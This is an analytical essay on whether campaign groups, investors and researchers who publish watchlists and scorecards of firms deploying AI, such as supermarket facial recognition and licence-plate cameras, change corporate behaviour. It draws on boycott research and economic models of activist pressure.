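# Can Civil Society Monitoring of AI Deployers Change What Companies Do?

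## Who deploys AI, who watches them and what counts as a result

In civil society monitoring of AI, groups outside government and industry (campaign organisations, unions, journalists, academic researchers) find out which organisations use AI systems and publish what they learn, hoping that those organisations will then behave differently. Some investors do much the same as shareholders. The method is older than AI. In the 1990s, anti-sweatshop campaigners named the clothing brands whose suppliers ran bad factories, and consumer groups had organised boycotts long before that. Business scholars call all of this private politics, meaning pressure on firms by activists to change conduct without a new law.

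Public debate about AI focuses mostly on the companies that build it, but much of the harm campaigners complain about happens in the shops, warehouses and hiring offices that buy and use it.

### Developers, vendors and deployers

Suppose a grocer wants to know when a shoplifter it has banned comes back. It rents cameras and an alert service from a security company, which licenses the face-matching software from a firm that trained the underlying model on a large collection of photographs. The grocer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations. The security company is the vendor, which sells a finished AI system to deployers, whether or not it built the model. The firm that trained the model is the developer, which builds an AI system or the model inside it. One company can fill two or all three of these roles.

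Foodstuffs South Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a system controlled by three companies. Foodstuffs, a New Zealand supermarket group, uses face-matching software from Vix Vizion, and its staff get alerts through a platform owned by Auror. Foodstuffs decides whose faces the cameras look for: people who used violence or a weapon in one of its supermarkets in the past 24 months, and people who behaved aggressively in the past 12. It excludes minors, although they are six of its ten worst offenders. It also chooses how close a match must be before staff are alerted. But Auror keeps the record of a match on its platform for seven years under its own retention policy, and the underlying error rate depends largely on Vix Vizion's software. A shopper whom staff wrongly throw out will blame the shop, which can take the cameras down but can't retrain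 the model.

One vendor usually serves many deployers. More than 125 British retailers use Facewatch, a live facial recognition service, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. A campaign that changed Facewatch's practices would affect all of them at once. Campaigners probably target supermarkets instead mainly because supermarkets have shoppers to lose and Facewatch doesn't.

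The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has a similar notion. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as any person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. A town council using AI is therefore a deployer, and so is a freelance recruiter who screens CVs with it, but a teenager using a chatbot for personal purposes is not. The Act's main supply-side category is the provider, rather than the "vendor" or "developer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Act calls a reseller a distributor, and a company that builds an AI model into its own system a downstream provider. A supermarket that commissioned a face-matching system and ran it under its own brand would be both provider and deployer.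 Deployers that are public bodies must also register their high-risk systems in an EU database, according to the European Commission's *Deployments* page.

The Act's drafters note in Recital 13, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that an AI system may affect people other than its deployer. That is the reason for outside monitoring. The people whose faces the cameras scan have no contract with anyone in the supply chain and often don't know it exists.

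### Who publishes what, and for whom

The simplest thing an outside monitoring group can publish is a watchlist, a public list of named firms that engage in a given practice. The word has a separate meaning in shops that use facial recognition, where it refers to their file of banned faces. Some groups list governments in the same way as firms. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, maps the country's facial recognition projects and pushes for transparency about them, according to CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations.

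A scorecard is a watchlist that also grades or ranks firms. *New Report and Scorecard Shows Which Retailers Are Using Facial Recognition* (2021), from the American digital rights group Fight for the Future, sorts large retailers into those that use facial recognition on people in their stores, those that don't and those that might. It lists Walmart and Kroger as users, and McDonald's and Best Buy as possible users because they had not clarified their policies. It lists Target and Costco as non-users because they had told the group that they did not use it. The release came out just before the Memorial Day sales, so shoppers were the obvious audience, but the group also used it to ask lawmakers for a ban.

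Those clean grades rely on the companies' own statements and cover only one practice. Target, Costco, CVS and Home Depot all had clean grades in 2021, but they are on Fight for the Future's *New Scorecard* (2026), a November list of retailers that scan customers' number plates.

Incident databases collect harms that have already happened, one event per entry. Under the AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide*, editors write a short neutral paragraph on each event, naming the system, its developer or its deployer where that helps and adding "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the evidence calls for it. The database's researchers have also charted the links among developers, deployers and alleged victims. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software for much of the sorting. A typical entry is *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies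 Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout* (2026). The British supermarket was extending Facewatch, a facial recognition system, to 150 stores, and an innocent customer was misidentified and ejected. An AI system wrote both the entry's summary and the reasons for classing the event as an incident.

This monitoring is aimed at regulators and researchers much more than shoppers. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* project found the raw incident databases too inconsistent for policymaking, so it uses a language model to classify 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database by cause, harm and severity. The entries depend on somebody, usually a journalist, having reported the event, so a firm's incident count partly reflects how newsworthy the firm is. Companies such as Sainsbury's do not have to respond to an entry.

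Investor coalitions, groups of shareholders who pool their votes, address public letters and formal proposals to company boards. The American Prospect (2026) reported that shareholders asked Home Depot and Lowe's to each publish a report on how they assess the privacy risks of sharing customer data, including number-plate images, with the police. Both boards resisted the request.

Outside researchers also test face-matching and hiring systems on inputs whose right answers they already know and publish the error rates, often separately for men and women or for lighter and darker skin. The results matter most to developers, whose engineers can fix the errors, and to public buyers such as city councils and police forces, which have to defend their purchases to voters.

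Campaigners rarely target only one audience. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, appealed to customers of the supermarket Asda after it announced a facial recognition trial in five stores. The Grocer reported that Asda received some 5,425 emails, by the group's count. The American campaign against Lowe's over its contract with Flock Safety, which sells number-plate cameras, targeted several audiences. Fight for the Future's *Lowe’s Home Improvement gets shunned in home state* (2026) lists protests at stores, a letter from 40 civil rights and privacy organisations, a shareholder proposal, criticism from state lawmakers in Connecticut and an oversight letter from members of Congress. Staff are an audience too, since they can leak, object or organise. If Lowe's dropped the contract tomorrow, it would be hard to tell which of these had caused it, and the letter from Congress is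 not private politics.

Few civil society organisations monitor AI deployers. In CIVICUS's survey of such organisations, 17% said that they try to influence how AI systems are developed, used or regulated. Nearly half do no such work, and about a third would like to. Deployers' failure to disclose when and how they use these systems was named by 45% as an obstacle to holding anyone accountable.

### From publication to less harm

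A list alone does not reduce harm. A group first has to choose the right target, the firm that its campaign names and presses to change. The target then has to make a concession, a public agreement to some or all of the campaign's demands. The concession needs follow-through, the promised change in practice, which somebody has to confirm by going back to check. The change also needs durability, meaning that it lasts after attention fades. Finally, there must be no displacement, in which the harm reappears at another firm, in another place or through another vendor.

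The case of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, shows how monitoring can stall partway. The consumer group Choice investigated the chain's use of facial recognition in 2022, according to Tasmanian Times (2024). Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, then opened its own investigation, and Bunnings paused the system until it concluded. In November 2024 the regulator found that Bunnings had breached privacy law and ordered it not to do so again. Bunnings appealed, and in 2026 a tribunal upheld part of the ruling but let the chain keep the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Partial tribunal victory allows Bunnings to keep facial recognition system*. Choice had named the right firm and Bunnings had paused the system, so a researcher who stopped following the case in 2023 would have recorded a success that didn't last. The supplier, Hitachi, was named only at the appeal, according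 to Biometric Update's *Hitachi revealed as Bunnings’ facial recognition supplier at OAIC appeal hearing*.

A subtler failure is symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts a policy, a committee or a report while the practice stays the same. The demand itself sometimes invites it. The shareholders at Home Depot and Lowe's asked for reports, so even a complete victory would have left every camera where it was. (They may well have seen the reports as a first step, and knowing what a firm does is worth something.)

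Displacement is a concern with number-plate cameras, because a city or shop under pressure may drop Flock and sign with a competitor. Stanley (2026), in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, warned that switching providers "won't necessarily improve anything". A campaign could win a concession and see it carried out without any noticeable change for drivers.

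A watchlist's overall effect is the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a watchlist is right about 90% of the firms on it, 30% of the correctly named firms concede, 60% of those follow through, 70% of the changes last, and 70% of the prevented harm does not return or move elsewhere. Multiplying these rates gives about 8%. Someone who studied only concessions would accurately report 30%.

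A tally of concessions leaves out spillover, the part of the benefit that comes from changes of practice at firms that were not targeted. For example, a chain that sees pickets outside a rival may quietly shelve its own plans for cameras.

Most research covers one link of this chain. Studies of boycotts tend to count concessions because newspapers report them. Studies of factories tend to measure conditions at the supplier and seldom track where the orders went afterwards. Few studies measure durability, which takes years, or displacement, which requires data about firms that nobody campaigned against. An estimate for the whole chain has to combine studies of different industries and decades, so it is unlikely to be precise.

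### How researchers try to measure an effect

The oldest method is the case history. A researcher uses documents and interviews to reconstruct who demanded what in one campaign, when the firm acted, and what reasons its managers later gave. Case histories are good for establishing the order of events and the motives behind them. They can't establish what the firm would have done without the campaign, and researchers like to write about dramatic campaigns, which are not typical.

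A panel study covers more firms in less detail. The researcher follows the same firms, perhaps several hundred, year after year, and records which of them faced a campaign and what changed. Comparing each firm with its own past controls for anything about it that stays fixed, such as its industry.

Campaigners do not pick targets at random. This can cause selection bias, the error that arises when targets differ from other firms in ways that also affect how they respond. Suppose 20 famous retailers and 80 obscure ones all use facial recognition, and a campaign names the 20 famous ones but has no effect. Over two years, 8 of the famous retailers and 8 of the obscure ones drop the technology for unrelated reasons. That is 40% of the named firms and 10% of the unnamed ones, so naming appears to have quadrupled the rate.

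The gap researchers observe between named and unnamed firms combines the effect of being named with any difference that would have existed anyway, and they can't see the two separately. Naming will look more effective than it is if campaigners choose winnable fights, and less effective if they choose the worst and most stubborn offenders. Comparing firms of the same size and fame corrects only for traits that somebody measured. Nobody measures whether a manager had already decided to let a camera contract lapse, although a well-connected campaign group may have heard about it. The bias starts before campaigners choose a target, because a group that finds AI users by reading privacy notices will list the firms that disclose, and those may be the most inclined to listen. Selection bias is the main difficulty because studying more firms makes the estimate look more precise without correcting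 it.

Difference-in-differences is a partial remedy. It compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose the share of listed shops using facial recognition falls from 60% to 40% after a watchlist appears, while the share among similar unlisted shops falls from 60% to 55%. The estimated effect of the list is (40 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −15 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the list, which no one can test directly. The assumption is doubtful when a group names a firm in the middle of a scandal, as often happens, because the firm was likely to change course anyway.

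The comparison group must also be unaffected by the listing. If unlisted shops gave up their cameras for fear of being listed next, the method would underestimate the effect. Displacement would make it overestimate the effect. Foodstuffs South Island's 2025 trial of facial recognition illustrates this with crime instead of cameras. Reportable incidents fell in the trial stores and rose in the group's other stores nearby. Using the nearby stores as the comparison would have counted the displaced incidents twice, once as a fall in the trial stores and again as a rise in the others.

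Natural experiments provide better evidence where researchers can find them. In these, a rule or accident unrelated to firms' willingness to change determines which of them get bad publicity. For example, a regulator might issue a press release only for fines above a set amount. Firms with fines just above and just below that amount are much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the press release. The finding applies to firms near the cutoff, and it may not hold for publicity from a campaign group's website.

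In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns firms to the treatment at random, so that on average the two groups differ in nothing else. Randomised trials of watchlists are rare because a campaign group that thinks a practice is harmful will not leave a random half of the offenders off its list. With only ten or twenty firms in all, random assignment would provide little evidence anyway. A group with a longer list could get most of the benefit by publishing the names at different times, in random order, though this would leave some firms alone for a few extra months.

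## Models of when a firm gives in to pressure

To correct for selection bias, a researcher needs some idea of how campaigners choose targets and why some targets give in. Economists have formally modeled both since the early 2000s, when many campaign groups had lost patience with legislatures and turned to companies. The models leave out personalities and luck, but they make definite predictions about which firms will change.

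### Demand, reward and harm

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, treat a campaign as an offer made up of a demand, a reward and a harm. The activist group moves first, telling the firm what it wants and what it will do if the firm agrees or refuses. The reward could be praise or a place on a list of reformed companies, and the harm could be a boycott, demonstrations or criticism of individual executives. The firm then accepts or refuses, with no bargaining.

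Let π(x₀) be the firm's profit under its current practices, π(x_D) its profit after meeting the demand, r the reward and h the harm. The firm concedes only if

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

Equivalently, the profit lost by changing, π(x₀) − π(x_D), must be no larger than h + r. Some firms refuse on principle even when this condition holds. The activist doesn't know which type of firm it faces and can only estimate the probability that the firm is responsive.

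The activist gains by raising its demand until the firm barely prefers accepting to refusing, so even a firm that concedes ends up worse off than if nobody had campaigned. Baron and Diermeier compare this to extortion. This also helps explain why campaigns are mostly threats. Rewards are hard to deliver, and they would make the disputed business more profitable and attract investment to it. The Rainforest Action Network, the American environmental group behind most of their examples, doubted that its praise would help a firm.

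Carrying out threats costs money too. RAN expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and it ran at most three at a time. A group of that size that keeps a watchlist of two hundred firms therefore poses little direct threat to most of them.

### The concession rule

A simpler version of the inequality drops the reward and allows for campaigns that flop. A firm concedes if

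c < p × D.

Here c is the cost to the firm of changing, including lost savings, fees for leaving a contract and any sales lost to rivals. D is the damage the campaign does if it succeeds in hurting the firm, and p is the probability that it succeeds if the firm refuses. The expected loss from refusing is pD. Both c and D must cover the same period, such as the next five years.

In a hypothetical example, a consumer chain would lose $2 million by giving up facial recognition. It thinks there is a 30% chance that a campaign would catch on, and that it would then lose $10 million. Its expected loss from refusing is 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million, which is more than $2 million, so it concedes. A warehouse operator faces the same two possible losses, but shoppers have never heard of it, and the chance that a campaign would catch on is only 5%. Its expected loss from refusing is $500,000, so it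 keeps the cameras.

The group could still win a change that costs the warehouse operator less than $500,000, such as a notice at the gate. This is why small demands succeed more often, and it may be why the shareholders at Home Depot and Lowe's asked only for reports.

For a firm that had already decided to drop its cameras, c is about zero, so counting its decision as a response to pressure introduces selection bias. Outsiders seldom know c, and managers are guessing at p. If the chain's managers had put p at 0.1 instead of 0.3, they would have refused.

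### Why campaigners single out one firm

Activists who object to a whole industry often start with one company. Baron and Diermeier give two reasons. First, this makes it easier for people to join in, since a motorist can avoid one brand of petrol more easily than petrol altogether. Second, rivals may change to avoid being targeted next.

RAN's campaign against logging in old-growth forests used both. The public didn't know the brands of timber companies such as Boise Cascade, so RAN went after their customers. The copy-shop chain Kinko's agreed quickly. Home Depot agreed to phase out old-growth timber, and Lowe's then gave in before RAN ran any of the advertisements it had prepared. Facing the loss of these buyers, Boise Cascade agreed to stop logging old-growth forests. Campaigners could put pressure on the warehouse operator in the invented example in the same way, through a well-known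 retailer that uses it.

The first firm to concede has higher costs than its rivals, so it wants them to follow. After a three-year fight, Citigroup agreed to limits on its financing of environmentally damaging projects, and its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next targets, to urge them to do the same. Bank of America conceded immediately, but JP Morgan Chase held out for a year.

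Campaigners sometimes pass over the worst offender. RAN chose Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand and a chairman who was thought to be sympathetic. In the model, the activist demands more and threatens more harm when a firm is more likely to respond.

One way a firm can avoid a campaign is to improve before anyone asks. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, the improvement needed to prevent a campaign is always less than half of what the activist would have demanded. If the firm has a 60% chance of being responsive, for instance, 30% of the demanded change is enough. But this only works if the activist can be trusted to leave an improved firm alone, or has another target to move on to. Otherwise, improving early gives the activist a higher starting point for its demand. Even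 a trustworthy group can't commit other groups to leaving the firm alone. Starbucks made concessions to moderate groups and then became a target for more radical ones.

The other way to deter activists is to look tough. A firm can fight shareholder proposals and lawsuits that would be cheaper to settle, so that activists will think it stubborn and target other firms. Firms that would give in have the most reason to do this, since they would otherwise face the harshest campaigns. Activism can therefore make some firms behave worse. The boards of Home Depot and Lowe's may have been sending this signal when they resisted the proposals on number-plate data, though they may just have thought the reports were a waste of money.

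Attacks on one firm seem to change others, but unevenly. Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, studied the 350 largest British companies by market value. They argued that a firm that improves its environmental performance after an attack on a competitor reduces the harm a future attack would do, but also becomes a more attractive target. They predicted that only firms with middling environmental performance for their industry would find improvement worthwhile, and their data supported this.

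### When the state may step in

Campaigners often want a law as well as a concession from the firm. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Bård Harstad, models a firm that can regulate itself at any time, activists who can boycott it, and a government regulator that may or may not be ready to impose a rule (explained for general readers in Egorov 2018).

The boycott is a war of attrition, in which both sides pay while it lasts and each hopes the other will quit first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a boycott costs a firm $100,000 a week and that giving in would cost it $2 million. Holding out for another week makes sense only if there is at least a 5% chance that the activists will quit in that week. If the activists spend $20,000 a week and value a win at $1 million, they need at least a 2% weekly chance that the firm will give in. In the standard solution, each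 side quits at the rate that makes the other indifferent between continuing and quitting, so each week the activists quit with a 5% chance and the firm gives in with a 2% chance. The boycott then lasts about 14 weeks on average, and the activists win about two times in seven. The firm's rate of giving in depends on the activists' costs because activists will keep up an expensive boycott only if the firm is likely to give in soon.

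Anger alone doesn't get a boycott going. Egorov noted that people announce airline boycotts after stories such as the dragging of a passenger from a flight, but these boycotts rarely catch on.

Why a firm regulates itself depends on whether there is an active regulator. Without one, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists and harms firms. With one, firms do it to head off a law, which benefits firms and harms activists. The firm does just enough to make a rule seem not worth the trouble, so activists get a mild voluntary measure instead of a strict legal one. Self-regulation also brings delay, though it saves the state some administrative costs. Bunnings seems to have acted more from fear of the state than of shoppers when it paused its facial recognition during an investigation by Australia's privacy regulator.

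The concession rule can include the probability g that the state will force the same change anyway. A firm that refuses then risks paying c as well as D, so it concedes if (1 − g) × c < p × D. The warehouse operator, with c = $2 million and p × D = $500,000, would give in if it thought a ban was more than 75% likely.

### Reputation over time

Baron and Diermeier model a single campaign. Later models follow a firm's reputation over several periods, which is relevant to how long a change in its behavior lasts.

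Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, assume that a better reputation always raises profit but that each further improvement adds less. Suppose a firm graded D earns $10 million, and grades C, B and A bring $16 million, $19 million and $20 million. If each step up costs $2 million, the firm will climb to B and stop, because an A is worth only $1 million more. An activist who knocks it back to C gives it a reason to start spending again. So the activist gains from damaging the firm's reputation even without making a particular demand. Because the firm knows this may happen, it also does more in advance as a kind of insurance.

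*Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2016), a longer-running version of their model, found that a firm may "coast on its reputation", doing less as its standing improves. Activists keep the firm working by criticizing it, which wears down its reputation, or by confronting it, which may set off a crisis. Confrontation is more likely for firms whose brand depends on being good citizens. Target and Costco may have coasted between Fight for the Future's two scorecards, though they may never have linked face scanning with number-plate scanning.

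Activists have reputations as well. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) models two things that a campaign group builds up: public awareness of its issue and belief in its ability to apply pressure. Awareness fades over time, and each year's level is a weighted average of the previous year's level and the visibility of the current campaign. If the previous year's level has a weight of 0.6 and the group stops campaigning entirely (a case outside the model), about a fifth of the awareness is left after three years.

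New groups do best to campaign on the day of a firm's annual meeting, when the press is watching but shareholders have already cast most of their votes. Established groups campaign earlier, while shareholders are still voting. In data on about 2,500 campaigns against American firms, Fioretti and colleagues found that campaigns at the meeting brought publicity but little immediate influence, while earlier ones raised support for shareholder proposals and were followed by better environmental and social scores. The effect was strongest where ownership was neither very concentrated nor very scattered. A new watchlist of companies that use AI may therefore have little effect in its first years, even if it would do better later.

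### What the models predict, and where AI may differ

The record of older campaigns can test the predictions below. Each depends on an assumption that may fail for AI deployers.

1. Firms with well-known consumer brands concede more often than firms that sell to other businesses. This assumes that customers can see the practice, or will believe someone who has. RAN's volunteers learned to recognise old-growth timber by walking the aisles of Home Depot. A rejected job applicant can't tell whether software read the CV. For hidden uses of AI, p may be low even at a famous company.

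2. Cheap changes come first. A shop can switch off a camera, but an employer whose hiring software is part of its payroll system may have to replace both, and the models assume that the firm is free to make the change by itself. The cost also moves: as AI systems improve, giving them up costs more, so a firm that would concede this year might refuse in two years' time.

3. A campaign against one firm changes the conduct of others, mainly those in the middle of the industry. Here the models assume that a firm avoids being next by improving. If a group finds its names by reading privacy notices, a firm can avoid being next by writing vaguer ones.

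4. Where a law looks likely, firms act sooner and offer less. The state has to be a plausible opponent of the practice for this to work. Police forces want the images from retailers' number-plate cameras, so a threat to ban them may not frighten anyone.

5. Changes last as long as the activist could credibly start again. Baron and Diermeier note that no target had been willing to sign an enforceable agreement with RAN, which relied on checking and on the threat of a new campaign. Citigroup sent it confidential data every quarter. The assumption is that somebody will notice a relapse, and a deployer can switch a software feature back on without any visible sign.

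6. Firms do less once the public thinks well of them. That assumes a good reputation has to be earned by good conduct. If a scorecard relies on what companies say about themselves, a firm can have the reputation without ever having made the effort.

7. Pressure shrinks the practice across the industry, because it lowers profits and discourages investment. The models mostly treat the harm as something that the targeted firm either causes or stops causing. But in *The value of NGO activism*, a study of campaigns against misleading environmental and social claims, firms accused over climate cut their direct emissions and often shifted them to their supply chains. A retailer could likewise hand its cameras to an outside security contractor. A vendor that loses a supermarket can sell the same software to the warehouse operator, whose p is 0.05, at almost no extra cost.

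## Which firms concede: records of boycotts, protests and shareholder campaigns

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, searched the news wires for boycotts between 1993 and 2009 against a random sample of 300 large American companies. They found 210, and in 22.4% of them, or about 47, the company gave in to some degree.

That is a good result for groups that mostly have little money, but it is easy to misapply. The companies had all been in the Fortune 500, and each had faced a boycott call that a journalist or press agency reported. A regional supermarket that is the 140th name on a list is in a different position. Guessing how it would respond requires knowing how companies become targets and which targets give in.

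### How companies become targets

The anti-sweatshop movement of the 1990s is a useful case because campaigners targeted only some large clothing companies, though nearly all of them could have been accused of using sweatshops. The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child followed 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000, according to Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014). About 40 of the companies became targets, most of them in more than one year.

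Larger companies were more likely to become targets, and so were companies with prominent brands or good reputations. Large companies with both were almost certain to become targets at some point. Companies that advertised heavily had more than twice the odds of becoming a target in a given year. Companies admired by executives in their own industry had nearly two and a half times the odds, enough to raise a 10% chance to a little over 20%. Relying on foreign factories made little difference for most types of company. Tultex, a sportswear company, bought shirts from a cramped Mexican factory much like a nearby one that made jeans for Liz Claiborne, but campaigners pursued Liz Claiborne over its suppliers in Central America and left Tultex alone.

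Running shops did not in itself attract campaigners, which counts against the idea that they target firms that deal directly with shoppers. Bartley and Child suspected that contact with shoppers matters more when a campaign appeals to people's concern for their own health, safety or dignity, and that a brand's wider image matters more when the campaign asks them to care about strangers. If so, a campaign against facial recognition in supermarkets should focus on the chains with the most customers, since the cameras scan the customers themselves. A campaign against software that screens job applicants looks more like the sweatshop case, because it asks people to care about strangers.

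King and McDonnell (2015) analyzed data on boycotts in *Good Firms, Good Targets* and found that activists were more likely to boycott companies with better reputations, and also companies that had announced more good works in the previous six months. Their explanation is that a company with a virtuous image looks worse when it misbehaves, and that a well-regarded target brings the cause more attention. Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, was troubled by the implication that irresponsible companies face little pressure to improve.

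It's not clear how far this finding extends. In the clothing data, having a charitable foundation or a place in an index of responsible companies made no clear difference once Bartley and Child accounted for size, brand and reputation. The finding also doesn't refute Baron and Diermeier's prediction that a firm can avoid a campaign by improving early. Announcing an improvement is much easier than making one, and an activist who investigates may find that little has changed.

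These results make it hard to measure what campaigns achieve. Campaigners choose companies partly because they have a lot of reputation to lose, and those companies are presumably the most likely to give in. This selection bias makes the 22.4% success rate a poor guide to how other companies would respond.

### What distinguishes the companies that give in

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied why some American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 won concessions and others did not. The main predictor was media attention. Boycotts with more coverage were more likely to win, especially if the company's reputation had recently fallen. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, an earlier fall in sales made no significant difference, even for boycotts with plenty of coverage.

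This fits the concession rule from the economic models. Coverage raises the chance that a campaign hurts the company, and a weakened reputation plausibly raises the damage. But causation could also run partly the other way, because reporters prefer to cover campaigns that look winnable, and a company that is already wavering is newsworthy.

Lost sales seem to account for little of a boycott's effect on companies. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, and media attention mattered more than the number of petition signatures. But Bartley found in earlier work that anti-sweatshop campaigns did reduce sales at specialised clothing and shoe brands.

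Shareholders react to boycotts faster than shoppers do. The Kellogg School of Management reported that King found a target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. For a company worth $20 billion, a 0.5% fall is $100 million, probably far more than the cost of taking down some cameras. But this loss is on paper, and in the sweatshop cases the falls were temporary.

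The two published accounts of King's concession rate differ. Kellogg gives about 25% for 133 boycotts that named 177 companies, while NewsOne reports that 53 of 144 companies conceded, or 37%. Part of the gap may come from whether boycotts or companies are counted, since a boycott that wins concessions from four companies is one success in the first count and four in the second. The lower rate is safer to plan with because it is close to the rate McDonnell and colleagues found in a separate sample.

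King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* compares what campaigners can control with what they can't. Established organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements all brought more media coverage, but none of them affected the share price, which depended more on the target than on the campaign. Large companies were vulnerable to both coverage and share price losses. Companies with high reputations suffered less in the stock market at first but drew more press.

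The subject of the complaint also matters. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%. In 1996 the American String Teachers Association called for a boycott of Burger King because a commercial made cello players look nerdy, and the press took much less interest.

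A protest can gain force from state support as well as from media coverage. In *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, Dixon and colleagues (2016) examined long-running campaigns by movement organisations against American corporations in the 1990s and early 2000s. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome instead of estimating the effect of each condition separately. Widespread protest helped campaigners when the target was highly visible and either the state took their side or the media scrutinised the company. The study also found several other combinations that went with success, and several that went with outcomes favourable to the company.

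On this evidence, a watchlist will do little without press coverage, however accurate it is. A group with few press contacts might do better by sending its findings to a regulator, if one is willing to act, as one was in the Bunnings case.

### What repeated targeting does to a company

About 78% of the boycotts in the larger sample won nothing that counted as a concession. McDonnell and colleagues thought that failed campaigns might still change how a company responds to the next one, and they tested this with shareholder proposals.

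Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, in *Through the mud or in the boardroom*, found that social movement organisations rely on boycotts and protests, while religious groups and activist investors rely on lawsuits and shareholder votes. Under the rules at the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's stock for a year could put a proposal on the ballot at its annual meeting. Proposals almost never pass, and those that do rarely bind the board. In one database, four of 1,181 proposals to the 250 largest American companies between 2006 and 2014 won a majority.

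Companies nonetheless have to do something about them, and they do it in public. A company can agree to the request, in which case the shareholder withdraws it. It can let the proposal go to a vote. Or it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, for permission to leave it off the ballot. McDonnell and colleagues turned a year's responses into a score for receptivity, meaning openness to activists' requests. If P is the number of social proposals that the company agreed to, N the number that it tried to exclude and V the total, the score is

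(P² − PN) / V² when P is larger than N, and

(PN − N²) / V² when N is larger than P.

If P and N are equal, the score is zero. A company that agrees to everything scores 1, and one that fights everything scores −1. A company with four proposals that agrees to two, fights one and lets one go to a vote scores (4 − 2) / 16, or 0.125.

Companies that activists keep attacking first try to manage the problem defensively, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015). Two popular ways are to publish an annual social responsibility report and to set up a board committee on the subject. In the sample it describes, the share of companies with such a committee rose from about 13% to 28% between 1993 and 2009, and the share publishing reports rose from almost nothing to about 26%.

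Companies that activists challenged more often were more likely to take these steps. Each additional boycott or proposal in one year raised the odds of a first report in the next year by about 16% and the odds of a new committee by about 26%. The estimate for reports is uncertain, as its margin of error just about reaches zero. The estimate for committees is firmer, and at that rate five challenges in a year roughly triple the odds.

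Boycotts were mainly associated with committees, while shareholder proposals were mainly associated with reports, though in one version of the analysis proposals predicted committees too. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a boycott threatens a company's public image, so the company wants someone to talk to its critics, while a proposal makes investors nervous, so the company wants to give them information.

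Companies were seldom simply doing what they had been asked to do. None of the proposals in the data were requests for a committee. There were 194 requests for a new or fuller report, but only three companies published their first report in the year after such a request.

The defensive measure then makes the company easier to influence. McDonnell and colleagues paired each of 121 adoptions of a report or committee with the most similar company that had not taken that step in the same year, and compared how the two companies' scores changed from the year before the adoption to the year after. The gap moved by 0.23 in favour of the adopters, about half of the normal variation in the score. Four years later, the shift was still 0.21.

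Most of that gap came from the comparison companies, whose scores fell by about 0.15, while the adopters' scores rose by less than 0.1. Committees and reports probably did more to keep companies from becoming less open than to make them more open.

A committee may make a company more responsive because its directors can take the blame when something goes wrong, which gives them a reason to listen. A report commits the company in public and gives outsiders figures to quote back at it. It also needs staff. King told Kellogg Insight that these reports often run to 200 or 300 pages, and that companies "in many cases" hire former activists to produce them. These people then argue for the cause inside the company.

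The standard example is Nike, which spent years denying responsibility for its suppliers' factories. After protests at more than 40 universities that had contracts with it, Nike adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and audited its factories over 600 times in the next five years. In 2001 it set up a board committee and began publishing an annual report. McDonnell and colleagues note that it had agreed to all but two of the social proposals from its shareholders in the previous twenty years. (Whether workers in the factories were better off is a separate matter, which depends on wage and employment data.)

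The matching may overstate the effect of committees, because a new chief executive who liked talking to activists might both set up a committee and accept more proposals. A more serious problem is that McDonnell and colleagues found no significant change in an outside agency's ratings of social responsibility after companies adopted a report or committee. They ran this check to rule out the possibility that the companies were becoming more responsible overall. The result helps to rule that out, but it also means that the greater openness did not come with better conduct that the raters could see.

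A retailer that responds to a campaign against facial recognition by creating an AI ethics committee may well be engaged in symbolic compliance. Campaigners still shouldn't dismiss the committee, because the retailer may be easier to deal with next time. But they should expect it to cooperate first on requests for information, which are easy to grant, and they would have to keep asking.

### Good news as a defence

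Companies can also respond to a boycott by publicizing their support for good causes, which is cheaper than conceding. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) counted the press releases in which companies associated themselves with causes such as disaster relief, schools or the arts. They matched each of 221 companies boycotted between 1990 and 2005 with a company of similar size and reputation that had been issuing a similar number of these releases.

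In the six months after a boycott began, the targets put out an average of 3.4 such releases, up from 2.4 in the six months before. The matched companies' average fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. None of the targets' releases after the boycott mentioned it. The targets publicized more good news, but they were no more likely to give money than before, and their gifts were no larger.

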